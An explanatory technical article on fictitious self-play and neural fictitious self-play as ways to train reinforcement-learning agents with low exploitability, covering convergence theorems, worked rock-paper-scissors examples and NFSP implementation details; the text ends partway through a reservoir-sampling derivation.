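# Fictitious self-play as a way to train agents that withstand adversarial opponents

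## What fictitious self-play is and what kind of robustness it aims at

Fictitious self-play (FSP) trains an agent to compete by having it play against a mixture of all the strategies its opponent has used so far, whereas simpler methods use only the opponent's latest version. It is based on a procedure that the mathematician George W. Brown devised around 1950 for solving two-player games. Researchers now use FSP for poker, video games, racing, driving and drones, mostly when they want an agent that an adversary cannot easily beat. They tend to call such an agent "robust", but the word has at least three meanings in this literature, and FSP has a mathematical guarantee for only one of them.

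### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network in current systems. Game theorists call a policy a "strategy", and the two words mean the same thing here.

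In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. An opponent can exploit a player who always chooses the same hand, so a sensible player uses a mixed strategy, drawing each action at random with fixed probabilities.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper half the time. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and draws with paper, gaining 0.5 a round on average. Always playing scissors would break even, and always playing rock would lose 0.5 a round. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the policy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent. The player's exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent gains on average, which here is 0.5 a round.

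A player who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because every reply breaks even on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, equivalently define a Nash equilibrium as a pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

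In symbols, let $V(\mu,\nu)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\mu$ against an opponent who uses $\nu$, and let $v$ be the value of the game, meaning the payoff when both play an equilibrium. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\mu) = v - \min_{\nu} V(\mu,\nu).$$

The minimax theorem guarantees that a finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. In a game that treats both players alike, $v$ is zero and the formula reduces to the largest average loss an opponent can inflict. Published exploitability figures need some care because definitions differ. Ding's (2026) Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines exploitability for each player separately and then adds the two, while Heinrich and Silver define it directly for the pair of strategies.

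An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, which protects its user from the worst case, but it may score far less than it could against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays paper, although always playing scissors would win a point every round.

### Why the latest opponent is a poor teacher

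When an opponent's policy stays fixed, the learner can treat it as part of the environment. Ding shows formally that the two-player game then becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, to which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies. But the algorithm finds whatever scores best against that one opponent, including tricks that work on nobody else. Training can therefore succeed completely and still produce a player that is as exploitable as the game allows. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best response to constant paper is constant scissors, which has the maximum exploitability of 1. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed a milder form of this in agents that learned side by side, each treating the others as part of its environment. The agents' policies overfitted to the partners and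 rivals they had trained with and generalised poorly to others.

An obvious fix is to let the opponent improve too. In plain self-play, the agent trains only against the current version of its opponent or of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine for two agents, in which one freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles.

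If self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with a player who always chooses rock, and each new version trains only against the last, the second version learns paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but all of them have an exploitability of 1. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a policy that beats the last version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as games where, if policy A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Cycles often occur in games where players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, and the 2019 paper lists rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft as examples.

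Plain self-play has a far better record in chess and Go, where both sides see the whole board, than in poker and other games with hidden information. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information. When information is hidden, it can oscillate instead and leave policies that are easy to exploit.

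Neural networks add forgetting to the problem. Once an old opponent has dropped out of training, nothing in the training signal preserves the skills that were useful against it. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) contains a concrete case. Controllers for a group of wind turbines trained in successive rounds against an adversary that introduced errors into their sensor readings. The controller from the ninth round had effectively forgotten how to run the turbines with clean readings. (One of the training schedules in the same study did keep its clean-sensor performance, so forgetting of this sort is a risk and not a certainty.)

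A softer version appears in *ShuttleArena* (2026), where an agent in a badminton simulation played against stored copies of its earlier selves, mostly recent ones. Progress tended to level off near three million steps, which is consistent with overfitting to a narrow style, though a plateau could have other causes. For the next three million steps, most of the opponents were older copies.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), however, found that in the card game Big 2, training against the current policy did better than training against earlier checkpoints, by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points across two learning algorithms. The proposed explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent already knows how to punish, so games against them waste some of its training. But an agent can score higher in play and still be more exploitable, so this result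 doesn't settle which agent would hold up better against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

### Responding to the whole past

In fictitious self-play, the agent learns at each stage a best response to the opponent's average strategy, which is the mixture of all the best responses the opponent has used so far, weighted by how often each was used. For the earlier player who began with rock and then learned paper, the average is half rock and half paper, the same mixture as in the example above. The best response to it is paper again, whereas plain self-play would have switched to scissors. The average is now one third rock and two thirds paper, and its exploitability has fallen from 1 to 0.5 to about 0.33. Exploitability can rise again for a while, but in two-player zero-sum games it tends to zero over the long run. Old behaviour stays in the mixture, so a policy that can no longer deal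 with rock loses points. However, the improvement is in the average strategy, not in the latest best response, which in this example is still constant paper and loses to scissors every time.

*Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a RAND Corporation memorandum, presented several procedures for solving games numerically. Brown published fictitious play under that name in 1951, calling it "fictitious" because he pictured a player simulating the game mentally before playing it. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that the procedure finds the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown had the players update in turn, while nearly all later authors have them update simultaneously. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

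Large applications remained rare for decades. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) suggested that this was because the classical procedure works on a list of complete game plans, whose length typically grows exponentially with the number of game states. Their fictitious self-play replaced the exact best response with reinforcement learning and the exact average with supervised learning, which trains the agent to imitate stored examples of its own play. A year later, Heinrich and Silver used a neural network for each of these two tasks and called the result neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). In Leduc, a poker game with a six-card deck, NFSP approached a Nash equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

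The idea has since been used well outside poker. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), the policies are written texts. A language model condenses an opponent's past policies into a single text that represents their uniform mixture, and the next best response is optimised against that text. The summary may not capture a true mixture, because a player who mixes rock and paper at random is hard to describe as one set of tactical principles.

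### Three meanings of "robust"

Robustness can mean being **hard for any opponent to beat**, which is called low exploitability. The guarantee for fictitious play covers this worst case, including an opponent who has studied the agent at length and trained only to beat it. A good record against a list of rivals is weak evidence of low exploitability. Ding observes that, apart from poker systems, many of the celebrated game-playing agents showed their strength against fixed agents, average human players, or experts in a few matches. He considers it highly unclear whether their policies would survive an adversary that adapts to them. The guarantee for fictitious play holds only if the game is of a suitable type, with two-player zero-sum games the standard case, and the learned best responses are close enough to the true ones.

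Robustness can also mean **coping with opponents not met in training**. In theory, low exploitability is enough for this, because it limits losses against any opponent, including unfamiliar ones. In practice, a trained network only approximates an equilibrium, and an unfamiliar opponent can steer play into positions that never came up in training, where the approximation may be poor. Users often also want the agent to play well against the strangers it will meet, not just to limit its losses. With teammates, or with more than two players, even the limit on losses may not hold.

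*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that training an agent against a diverse pool of its past selves encourages skills that stay useful against a wide range of opponents and discourages specialising against one. That is plausible, but the past selves all come from a single training run and may share the same weaknesses. Finding out requires experiments with opponents from outside that run. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses cross-play, in which agents trained by different methods play each other.

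Robustness can mean coping with changed physics or disturbances, such as wind on a drone, a heavier load on a robot or a drifting sensor. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover these changes by default, because an equilibrium belongs to one game with fixed rules and dynamics. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can exploit a player who chooses all three moves with equal probability. Suppose that player is then forbidden to play rock, while the opponent still can. If the player splits the probability evenly between paper and scissors, an opponent who always plays scissors gains 0.5 points a round on average. The safest strategy in the changed game is to play paper one third of the time and scissors two thirds, which limits the average loss to a third of a point a round. Training on the original game would not have produced this strategy.

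*When Actions Disappear* (2026) ran a large version of this test, in which an adversary removed some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play, including NFSP agents. All five learning algorithms, tested across seven environments, were brittle. In Leduc poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and further training did not restore the agents' performance. An agent trained for equilibrium by the standard method can therefore still fail badly when conditions change.

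One way around this is to add an adversary that chooses disturbances such as wind or sensor error, so that the changed conditions become moves in the game. In principle, the guarantee can then cover these disturbances, but only those the adversary can choose. Checking robustness to any others still requires an experiment under the changed conditions.

The experiments should vary the opponent and the conditions together. Samvelyan considers an agent in a competitive game robust if it does well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. He trained agents for this in simulated laser tag and car racing, looking for the pairings of opponent and environment in which an agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. The worst pairing need not combine the opponent and the track that are each hardest on average, so an agent can pass separate tests against tough opponents and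 on tough tracks and still have a serious weakness against a particular opponent on a particular track.

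## What averaging over past play guarantees, and how slowly

The guarantee of low exploitability rests on a very simple update. In every round of classical fictitious play, each player mixes a new best response into their own average. If $\mu_k$ is one player's average after $k$ rounds, $\nu_k$ is the opponent's, and $b_{k+1}$ is a best response to $\nu_k$, then

$$\mu_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\mu_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,b_{k+1}.$$

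These weights give every past response an equal share of the average, so after 100 rounds the first and latest responses each make up 1 per cent. As the rounds continue, each new response can change the average less. In round 1,000, a new response can change the probability of any action by at most 0.1 percentage points. This damps the endless switching of plain self-play but also makes the method slow.

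### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose two players both open with rock and break ties between equally good responses in the order rock, paper, scissors. They will then make identical moves throughout, so one record covers both.

The best response can be found by counting the opponent's past moves. Suppose the opponent has played rock $r$ times, paper $p$ times and scissors $s$ times. Against that history, rock would have scored $s-p$, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper would have scored $r-s$, and scissors $p-r$. The player next chooses the move with the largest total, and that total divided by the number of rounds is the exploitability of the opponent's average play.

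| Round | Move in fictitious play | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Move when answering only the last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | Scissors |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | Rock |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 0.40 | Paper |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 0.33 | Scissors |
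| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0.29 | Rock |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 0.25 | Paper |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | Scissors |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 0.20 | Rock |

The exploitability rises once, in round 4. After round 3, paper and scissors are equally good responses, and the tie rule selects paper. Scissors would have lowered exploitability to 0.25.

The last column shows the endless cycle of plain self-play. Averaging those moves afterwards would work well in this game, but only by luck, because the cycle happens to spend a third of its time on each move. Suppose a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1. The best answer to any single move stays the same, so the cycle still gives each move a third of the time, but an opponent who always plays rock now gains a third of a point per round on average against that mixture. The equilibrium is now one quarter rock, one half paper and one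 quarter scissors. Fictitious play moves toward this equilibrium because its responses depend on how much each move would have earned against the whole record.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that, with the original payoffs and this tie rule, the moves come in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so the first $n$ runs fill $n^2$ rounds. The largest total score grows by only about two thirds of a point per run, so after $t = n^2$ rounds the exploitability is about $\tfrac{2}{3}n/n^2$, which equals $2/(3\sqrt{t})$. Reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 4,400 rounds, even with only three moves in the game. The runs lengthen because a player repeats a move until the accumulated record favours another, which takes more rounds as the record grows.

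### From exact to approximate best responses

By Robinson's theorem, exploitability tends to zero in finite two-player zero-sum games, whatever the opening moves and however the players break ties. The proof works by induction, removing one row or column of the payoff table at a time, as Daskalakis and Pan (2014) explain in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*.

The theorem assumes exact best responses. A player with a payoff table can compute those, but reinforcement learning produces only an approximate best response, with an error of unknown size. Robinson's result alone therefore does not guarantee anything about FSP.

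Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved the version that FSP relies on. Van der Genugten had already shown in 2000 that zero-sum fictitious play tolerates slightly wrong responses if the errors shrink on a particular schedule. Leslie and Collins allowed far more freedom. Their update is

$$\mu_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_{k+1})\,\mu_k + \alpha_{k+1}\left(b^{\varepsilon}_{k+1} + M_{k+1}\right),$$

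where $b^{\varepsilon}_{k+1}$ is any strategy that scores within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best response, $\alpha_{k+1}$ is the weight of the new response, and $M_{k+1}$ is an error in the averaging step. In two-player zero-sum games the averages still converge to the set of Nash equilibria, on three conditions:

- The shortfall $\varepsilon_k$ goes to zero. Any speed will do.
- The weights $\alpha_k$ go to zero, but their sum is infinite. With a finite sum, the average could run out of movement before it had escaped a bad start.
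- The averaging errors cancel out over long stretches of play.

Classical fictitious play is the special case with $\alpha_k = 1/k$ and no errors. The proof compares the process with an idealised version in which the average moves smoothly towards the current best response. Each real step is a piece of that smooth motion plus an error, and if the errors fade, both processes end up in the same places.

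The freedom to choose $\alpha_k$ is useful because early opponents are usually bad, and a slower decline in the weights reduces their share of the average sooner. But the weights can decline too slowly. Leslie and Collins tried a weight of $1/\log(n+2)$ in matching pennies, a two-action guessing game. After 200 plays, each new response still carried a weight of about 0.19 and the average showed no sign of converging, even though this schedule satisfies the theorem's conditions.

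They also constructed a learning process that meets all the conditions. Each player sees only their own rewards and needn't know there is an opponent. The player estimates what each action is worth, gradually shifts their strategy towards the actions with the highest estimates, and tries the others often enough to keep the estimates accurate. The estimates have to adapt faster than the strategies change, or they would reflect how the opponent used to play. In a two-action game with an equilibrium of two thirds to one third, both players' strategies spiralled into the equilibrium over ten million rounds.

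This is what licenses reinforcement learning in FSP. While the opponent's average stays fixed, a learner that gets close to the highest possible reward has by definition found an approximate best response, and its remaining error is $\varepsilon_k$. Errors in imitating past play go into $M_k$. What remains is to keep $\varepsilon_k$ shrinking while the opponent's average moves, and here Heinrich and colleagues derived a helpful bound. If a policy falls short of the best response by $\varepsilon_k$, and the opponent then mixes in a new response with weight $\alpha$, the old policy's shortfall rises to at most

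$$\varepsilon_k + \alpha\,(R - \varepsilon_k),$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. With payoffs from −1 to 1, a shortfall of 0.05 and a weight of 0.01, the new shortfall is at most 0.0695. The learner has about 0.02 to make up, so it can start from its previous policy instead of from nothing. Heinrich and colleagues took this as a sign that a finite amount of learning in each round might be enough.

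The guarantee might not hold in practical systems, because they break most of its conditions. A training run gives each best response a limited budget, so the remaining error may not shrink towards zero. A network of fixed size may keep some error however large the budget. Researchers can't measure this error directly without the true best response.

The averaging can also be inaccurate. Heinrich and colleagues store games in a fixed-size memory and overwrite the oldest, which they warn can distort the estimate of the opponent's average play. Such a memory also gives new play a constant weight, whereas the theorem requires that weight to shrink. A network that imitates past play tends to repeat the same mistakes, so its errors need not cancel out. If they persist, the agent would probably remain exploitable by a roughly similar amount, but the theorem doesn't guarantee even that. The theorem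 is better read as a reason to think the design is sensible than as a guarantee about any particular trained agent.

### How fast the gap closes

Leslie and Collins's theorem does not give a convergence rate. Robinson's proof implies one for exact fictitious play, but it is very slow. For a game with $m$ actions on one side and $n$ on the other, the proof implies that after $t$ rounds the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten actions each, the exponent is $-1/18$. If the constant is 1, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after $10^{36}$ rounds.

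Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. The conjecture was plausible because fictitious play converges at this rate in rock-paper-scissors, many related learning algorithms achieve it too, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at $1/t$. But for more than fifty years, nobody improved on Robinson's bound or found a counterexample.

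Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in 2014. In their game both players name a number from 1 to $n$, and the first player wins a point if the numbers match. The gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$, which is nearly as slow as Robinson's bound allows. They built the slow sequence of moves for $n$ numbers by nesting the slow sequence for $n-1$ numbers inside it. The construction needs players who break ties differently from round to round, in the way that slows convergence most, so a weaker form of the conjecture, for ordinary tie rules, survived. In their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, the rate looked like the $t^{-1/2}$ that Karlin conjectured. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, listed fast convergence under natural tie rules as an open question. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that the same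 game converges at $t^{-1/2}$ if each player always breaks ties by one fixed order of preference.

Wang settled that question in 2025 with a counterexample to Karlin's conjecture. In this game, each player has ten actions and the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first round, so the tie rule does not matter. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and fictitious play cycles through the copies, spending a long stretch in each. The payoffs between the copies cancel the progress made in each, so every return to a copy is like starting it afresh. The tenth action is played only in the first round, to set up the required initial scores.

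In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single exponent, however small, works for all zero-sum games. This also ruled out a weaker version of the conjecture with a smaller exponent. For every whole number $k$ of 2 or more, they constructed a game with a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarge the game. Each enlargement keeps the old game intact and adds a few actions whose payoffs repeatedly restore the relative scores from an earlier stage, so fictitious play has to run through long stretches of the old game again. The game for a given $k$ has $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and, again, no ties after a prescribed first move. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

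The exponents make an enormous difference to the number of rounds. The table takes the constant in front of each rate as 1:

| Rate | Actions per player in the 2026 games | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 | 10 thousand |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | 1 thousand | 1 million |
| $t^{-1/5}$ | 31 | 100 thousand | 10 billion |

The real constants depend on the game. For rock-paper-scissors the constant is about 4/3, which turns ten thousand rounds into nearly eighteen thousand.

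Even the ten thousand best responses in the top row would take almost fourteen months if each required an hour-long training run. FSP saves some of this time by carrying over the previous policy and learning a little in each round, but each response is then only approximate. Either way, a practical run stops long before the asymptotic guarantee is of much use, so the resulting policy's exploitability has to be measured.

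The slow games are artificial, with payoffs carefully chosen to produce the delay. On randomly generated games, researchers typically see a rate close to Karlin's $t^{-1/2}$, though nobody has proved this for random games in general. Existing proofs cover narrower classes. One is the positive diagonal games, in which the first player scores only when both players choose the same action, and the prize may depend on the action. The proof for these games requires each player to break ties in a fixed order. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves Karlin's rate for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, when both players start alike and use the same tie-breaking rule, whichever it is. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game ensure the faster rate in general, so a user with a new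 game has no general way to tell which row of the table applies.

### An average that never settles

Convergence in these theorems means that the average approaches the set of equilibrium strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, this set contains a single strategy, so the average converges to it. Some games have many equilibria, and the average can keep moving among them without converging to any one.

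*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives a small example. One player chooses top or bottom, and the opponent chooses left, middle or right. Against left, the first player scores 1 for top and 0 for bottom. Against middle, the scores are reversed, and against right, either choice scores 1/4. The first player can guarantee an average of 1/4 by playing top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, but can't guarantee more, because the opponent can always play right. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the share of rounds in which the first player chose top kept swinging between 1/4 and 3/4.

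This happens because the opponent's best response is the right column when the share of top is well inside the range, and that column pays the first player the same for top and bottom. The first player gets no new evidence for preferring either row, so it keeps playing whichever was ahead. The average drifts until it leaves the range, the opponent switches to a column that penalizes that row, and the first player's preference eventually flips.

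Moon proves that the average strategy of a player cannot converge to any single point, under any tie rule, if all of the following hold:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats against every reply. (Removing such actions first usually takes care of this.)
- The player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive measure. Among mixtures of three actions, for example, they must cover an area and not just a line.
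- Every one of those equilibrium strategies gives every action a positive probability.
- The player's average starts outside the region, which is automatic for a player with no prior history.

These conditions are sufficient, but Moon's simulations suggest they aren't all necessary. Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost surely have a single equilibrium, so they avoid the problem. It is more likely to arise when payoffs are whole numbers, as in games scored by win, loss or draw.

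The wandering does not reduce robustness, because every strategy in the region has zero exploitability. It does mean that the decision to stop training should depend on measured exploitability rather than on whether the average strategy has stopped changing. In Moon's games the average never settles, although it gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium set. An average can also seem settled while it is still far from equilibrium, because the weight $1/(k+1)$ makes every average change very little per round late in training.

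### Shapley's game and the zero-sum assumption

The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a variation on rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum, and in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. Player A scores a point for making the same move as B, player B scores a point for making the move that beats A's, and every other outcome scores nothing. *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes A as wanting to copy B, and B as wanting to stay one step ahead of A. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose all three moves with equal probability.

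If both players open with rock, B's best response is paper, and B keeps playing it until paper dominates the record and A starts copying it. B then turns to scissors, A eventually follows, and B turns to rock. The players keep cycling through the same six pairs of moves. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors also cycles, but there each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so the $n$th run makes up about $2/n$ of the record and its influence on the average fades. In Shapley's game, each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up nearly a third of the record however long the players continue, and the averages keep swinging by large amounts.

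The starting point matters somewhat. Shapley fixed an opening move for each player. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started from random mixed strategies instead and reached equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this type. This is a reason to try several starts, though doing so doesn't guarantee convergence to equilibrium.

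Suppose both players' best responses stay the same for a round, and each player mixes theirs into their average strategy with weight $\eta$. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) shows that in a zero-sum game the gap is then multiplied by exactly $1-\eta$. The payoff from the new pair of moves is a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other, so it cancels when their possible gains are added. Without that cancellation, the two players' possible gains need not fall together, and one player's adjustment can keep creating opportunities for the other.

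Fictitious play does converge in some other classes of games. Leslie and Collins list potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change, and nearly all two-player games in which one player has only two actions. But in these classes an equilibrium does not limit a player's losses against an arbitrary opponent, so convergence does not guarantee robustness. A designer can easily leave the zero-sum class by accident, for example by using a racing reward that penalises both cars for a collision.

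### Faster variants

Most attempts to speed up fictitious play are meant to stop it from overshooting. Markakis and Santorinaios replace the fixed weight $1/(k+1)$ with whatever weight makes the gap smallest after the current step. A purely greedy rule gets stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can reach a tie after one step, at which point the best weight is zero. Their "almost greedy" version therefore sets a small minimum weight. They prove a rate of $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game and that they could not bound. In a random game with 50 actions per player, their method reached a gap of 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, while classical fictitious play took around 195. However, the minimum weight makes progress level off at a gap of roughly its square root. A more serious limitation for FSP is that choosing the weight requires computing the gap at every step, which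 takes little computation with a payoff table but a great deal when each best response requires reinforcement learning.

*Anticipatory fictitious play*, from Cloud, Wang and Kerr, in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2023), needs only best responses. Each player first works out the response the opponent would make under ordinary fictitious play, adds it provisionally to the opponent's average, and then responds to the result. Only this second response enters the player's own average. In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the same opening and tie rule, the moves become rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, and the average is exactly one third of each after six rounds. That takes ten best responses per player, after which ordinary fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.18. (NFSP also has an "anticipatory" parameter, but it controls how often an agent plays its best response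 instead of its average.)

Cloud and colleagues proved that the variant converges at a rate of $1/t$ in cyclic games with three or four moves and in a family of games where each strategy improves on the last. For zero-sum games in general, they proved only that it satisfies the same worst-case bound as the original. They also compared the two on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, giving each the same number of best responses. The variant did better in about half the games after six best responses and in nearly all of them after 130. Switching to the variant takes one line of code in an existing reinforcement learning implementation of fictitious play.

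## Building the training loop with neural networks

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can average past strategies by counting moves. But in a game with a sequence of decisions, such as a poker hand or a drone chase, averaging the action probabilities separately in each situation gives the wrong strategy. An FSP training loop has to get this average right because the convergence theorem applies only to the average strategy. Researchers represent the average with neural networks in two main ways. They either train a second network to imitate the agent's past best responses, or keep the old policies and pick one at random for each game.

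### Averaging in games of many moves

Suppose a poker player tosses a fair coin before each hand to choose between two strategies. Strategy A opens with a bet 90 per cent of the time and always calls a raise. Strategy B opens with a bet 10 per cent of the time and always folds to a raise. Averaging the two strategies separately in each situation gives a player who opens with a bet half the time and calls half of all raises.

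The coin-tossing player, by contrast, calls 90 per cent of raises, because a player who has bet was probably using A. Over 100 hands against an opponent who raises every bet, A comes up about 50 times and produces 45 bets and 45 calls, while B produces 5 bets and 5 folds. An opponent trained against the version that calls 50 per cent of raises would bluff far too often against the real mixture.

The correct average weights each strategy by the probability of reaching the situation. For strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, used with probabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the average plays action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

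$$\sigma(s,a) = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1(s)\,\pi_1(s,a) + \lambda_2 x_2(s)\,\pi_2(s,a)}{\lambda_1 x_1(s) + \lambda_2 x_2(s)}.$$

Here $x_i(s)$ is the product of the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions on the way to $s$. The cards and the opponent's moves affect both strategies equally, so they cancel. In the example, $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, which gives a calling probability of $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$. A strategy that never reaches a situation does not affect the average there.

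The formula assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done in the game. A network that receives only the current observation may be unable to reproduce the mixture, because different histories can produce the same observation.

Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in Leduc poker, running each for 400,000 rounds from five random starts. Exploitability stayed noisy with state-by-state averaging. Weighted averaging reached a much better approximation to equilibrium in every run.

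A learning system doesn't need to calculate these weights. If the agent plays the same number of whole games with each past best response, the recorded data already reflects how often each response reaches each situation. In the example, 45 of the 50 recorded replies to a raise would be calls, so a network trained to predict the replies would learn the correct calling probability of 90 per cent. Ideally, all these games are against the same opponents. Heinrich and colleagues used the opponents' current average strategy, which changes more slowly as training continues, so the resulting bias should fade.

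Sampling also concentrates computation on situations that are likely to occur. In a game based on the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with realistic assumptions about each player's cards, sampled FSP reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds. The exact method, which visits every state in every training iteration, was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. In six-card Leduc, which is small enough to search completely, the exact method was clearly better.

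### Neural fictitious self-play, step by step

In NFSP, each player has two networks, each of which learns from its own memory. The value network estimates the eventual reward of each available action, and the player's approximate best response is to choose the action with the highest estimate. The imitation network gives a probability for each action and represents the player's average strategy.

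Both players run the same loop:

1. At the start of a game, the agent chooses one policy for the whole game. It follows its best response with probability $\eta$, the mixing parameter, and its average strategy otherwise. Heinrich and Silver set $\eta$ to 0.1.
2. After every move, the agent stores the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation in the value network's memory. When this memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.
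3. If the agent is following its best response in this game, it also stores the situation and action for the imitation network. Games played with the average strategy add nothing to this memory.
4. At regular intervals, the agent updates both networks on random batches from their memories. In Leduc, it made two updates per network for every 128 moves.

The value network learns by Q-learning. For a stored move with reward $r$ that led to situation $s'$, the update shifts the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

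$$r + \max_{a'} Q'(s',a'),$$

which is the reward received plus the value of the best action available next. $Q'$ is an older copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally to keep the target steady. (Q-learning with a deep network, a memory and such a copy is known as DQN, for deep Q-network.) Q-learning can learn about the best action from games in which the agent did something else, so the 90 per cent of games played with the average strategy are still useful to it. The imitation network simply learns to give high probability to the actions in its memory.

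Each agent should train against the other's average strategy, but if both always played their averages, the imitation networks would have no new best-response games to copy. If they always played their best responses, each would train against the other's latest version, as in plain self-play. The mixing parameter $\eta$ sets a compromise. With $\eta = 0.1$, each agent plays its average strategy in 90 per cent of games and its latest best response in the rest. The earlier player, whose average is half rock and half paper and whose latest response is paper, would then play 45 per cent rock and 55 per cent paper. This mix is a small step in the direction the average is already moving, so it acts as a forecast of the average. Theoretical work on fictitious play in continuous time suggests that responding to such a forecast can stabilise learning, provided $\eta$ suits the game.

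*Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) applies this design to a game in which a patrolling drone hides its battery level from an attacker, because separately trained DQN agents kept cycling through strategies.

### Why the imitation memory needs reservoir sampling

The imitation network has to learn from the agent's entire history of best responses, but its memory has a fixed size. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of that history. If the memory has room for $K$ moves, the agent stores the first $K$. After that, it stores the $n$th move with probability $K/n$, overwriting a randomly chosen entry, and otherwise discards the move.

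Every move so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. Before move $n$ arrives, each earlier move is there with probability $K/(n-1)$. The new move overwrites any particular entry with probability $\frac{K}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{n}$, so an earlier move is still there afterwards with probability

$$\frac{K}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{K}{n}.$$

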